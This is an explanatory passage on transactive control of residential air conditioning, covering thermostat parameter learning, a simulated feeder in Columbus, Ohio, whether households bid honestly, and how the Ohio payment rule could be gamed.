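Households rarely know the thermal properties of their homes, so the thermostat has to estimate them. It stores one temperature reading per minute for the last six hours and starts from a rough guess of the parameters. It uses this guess to estimate how the temperatures changed, including that of the building's mass, which it cannot measure. It then finds the parameters that best fit these estimates and repeats both steps until the results stop changing, a method called expectation maximisation. In a test with initial guesses up to 10 per cent off, the average error in the bids was below 1 per cent, and the bids remained accurate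 when the guesses were up to 50 per cent off. The bids can be accurate without the true parameters because they depend mainly on the room's temperature now and five minutes later.

### A simulated summer in Columbus

Li and colleagues tested the mechanism on 1,000 simulated homes using weather from two August days in Columbus, Ohio, one mild and one hot. Other appliances used 12 megawatts (MW) throughout, and the feeder could carry 15 MW, which left 3 MW for air conditioning. When the thermostats had exact thermal parameters, total power stayed below the limit on both days.

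Running the learning method in every home for a whole day would have taken too much computing time, so Li and colleagues added a 2 per cent error to the bids instead. Power then stayed below the limit 84 per cent of the time, and otherwise exceeded it by 1.1 per cent on average and 3.3 per cent at worst. The largest excess was about 0.5 MW, a sixth of the power available for air conditioning. Li and colleagues suggest setting the cap slightly below the true limit to allow for such excesses.

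They also tried three simpler rules:

- Passing on the wholesale price, with no adjustment for the feeder, let demand exceed the limit on warm afternoons.
- The original GridWise bids, combined with the new pricing rule, did not produce the planned demand.
- Multiplying the wholesale price by 2.6 whenever the feeder was full kept demand below the limit, but total welfare was lower than under the new mechanism. Li and colleagues found the factor by trial and error in the simulation, and a real company would have to choose a more cautious one.

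### Whether households would bid honestly

Li and colleagues prove that honest bidding is a dominant strategy in this mechanism, but they assume that every household is a price taker. They also treat each five-minute period separately, which ignores that cooling now reduces the need for cooling later. Their uniform-price mechanism for many periods drops both assumptions, but it guarantees only that a household gains little by lying.

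One test of whether price taking is realistic changed the bid of a single simulated household and recorded the largest effect on the price. The feeder's capacity grew in proportion to the number of households. With 10 households, the price moved by up to about 35 per cent. With more than 200 it moved by less than 1 per cent, and with more than 500 by less than 0.4 per cent. By this standard, both field trials were too small for price taking to be realistic. GridWise had about 30 homes on the market price, and the Ohio feeders averaged fewer than 50 each. But the Ohio price took only two values during the tests, so one household could hardly have moved it.

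Neither trial tested deliberate misreporting. Software computed the bids, and participants chose only their temperatures and comfort settings. In GridWise, 67 per cent of the thermostat settings were the balanced option that everybody started with, so many people may never have thought about their bids. Honest errors did occur in Ohio, where installers entered an estimate of each air conditioner's power and most machines drew more than the estimate.

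The payment rule in Ohio left room for gaming. During an event, the company refunded the difference between the market price and the base price, so households in effect paid only the base price for the power they used. As in the charging example, a refund that grows with a household's own purchases removes its reason to buy less. The company made up for this by paying households whose bids lay between the base price and the market price, reasoning that they had given up cooling they wanted.

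A household could collect this payment without giving up anything. Suppose the base price is $50, and the household from the earlier example is content with its target of 74°F and has a room at 73°F. Its bid is $45, so it gets no payment. If it lowers the target to 72°F just before an event, its bid rises to $55. The market clears far above that, so the air conditioner stays off, as it would have anyway, and the household gets paid. Most of the events took place on weekday afternoons and evenings, so an attentive household might have guessed when to do this.
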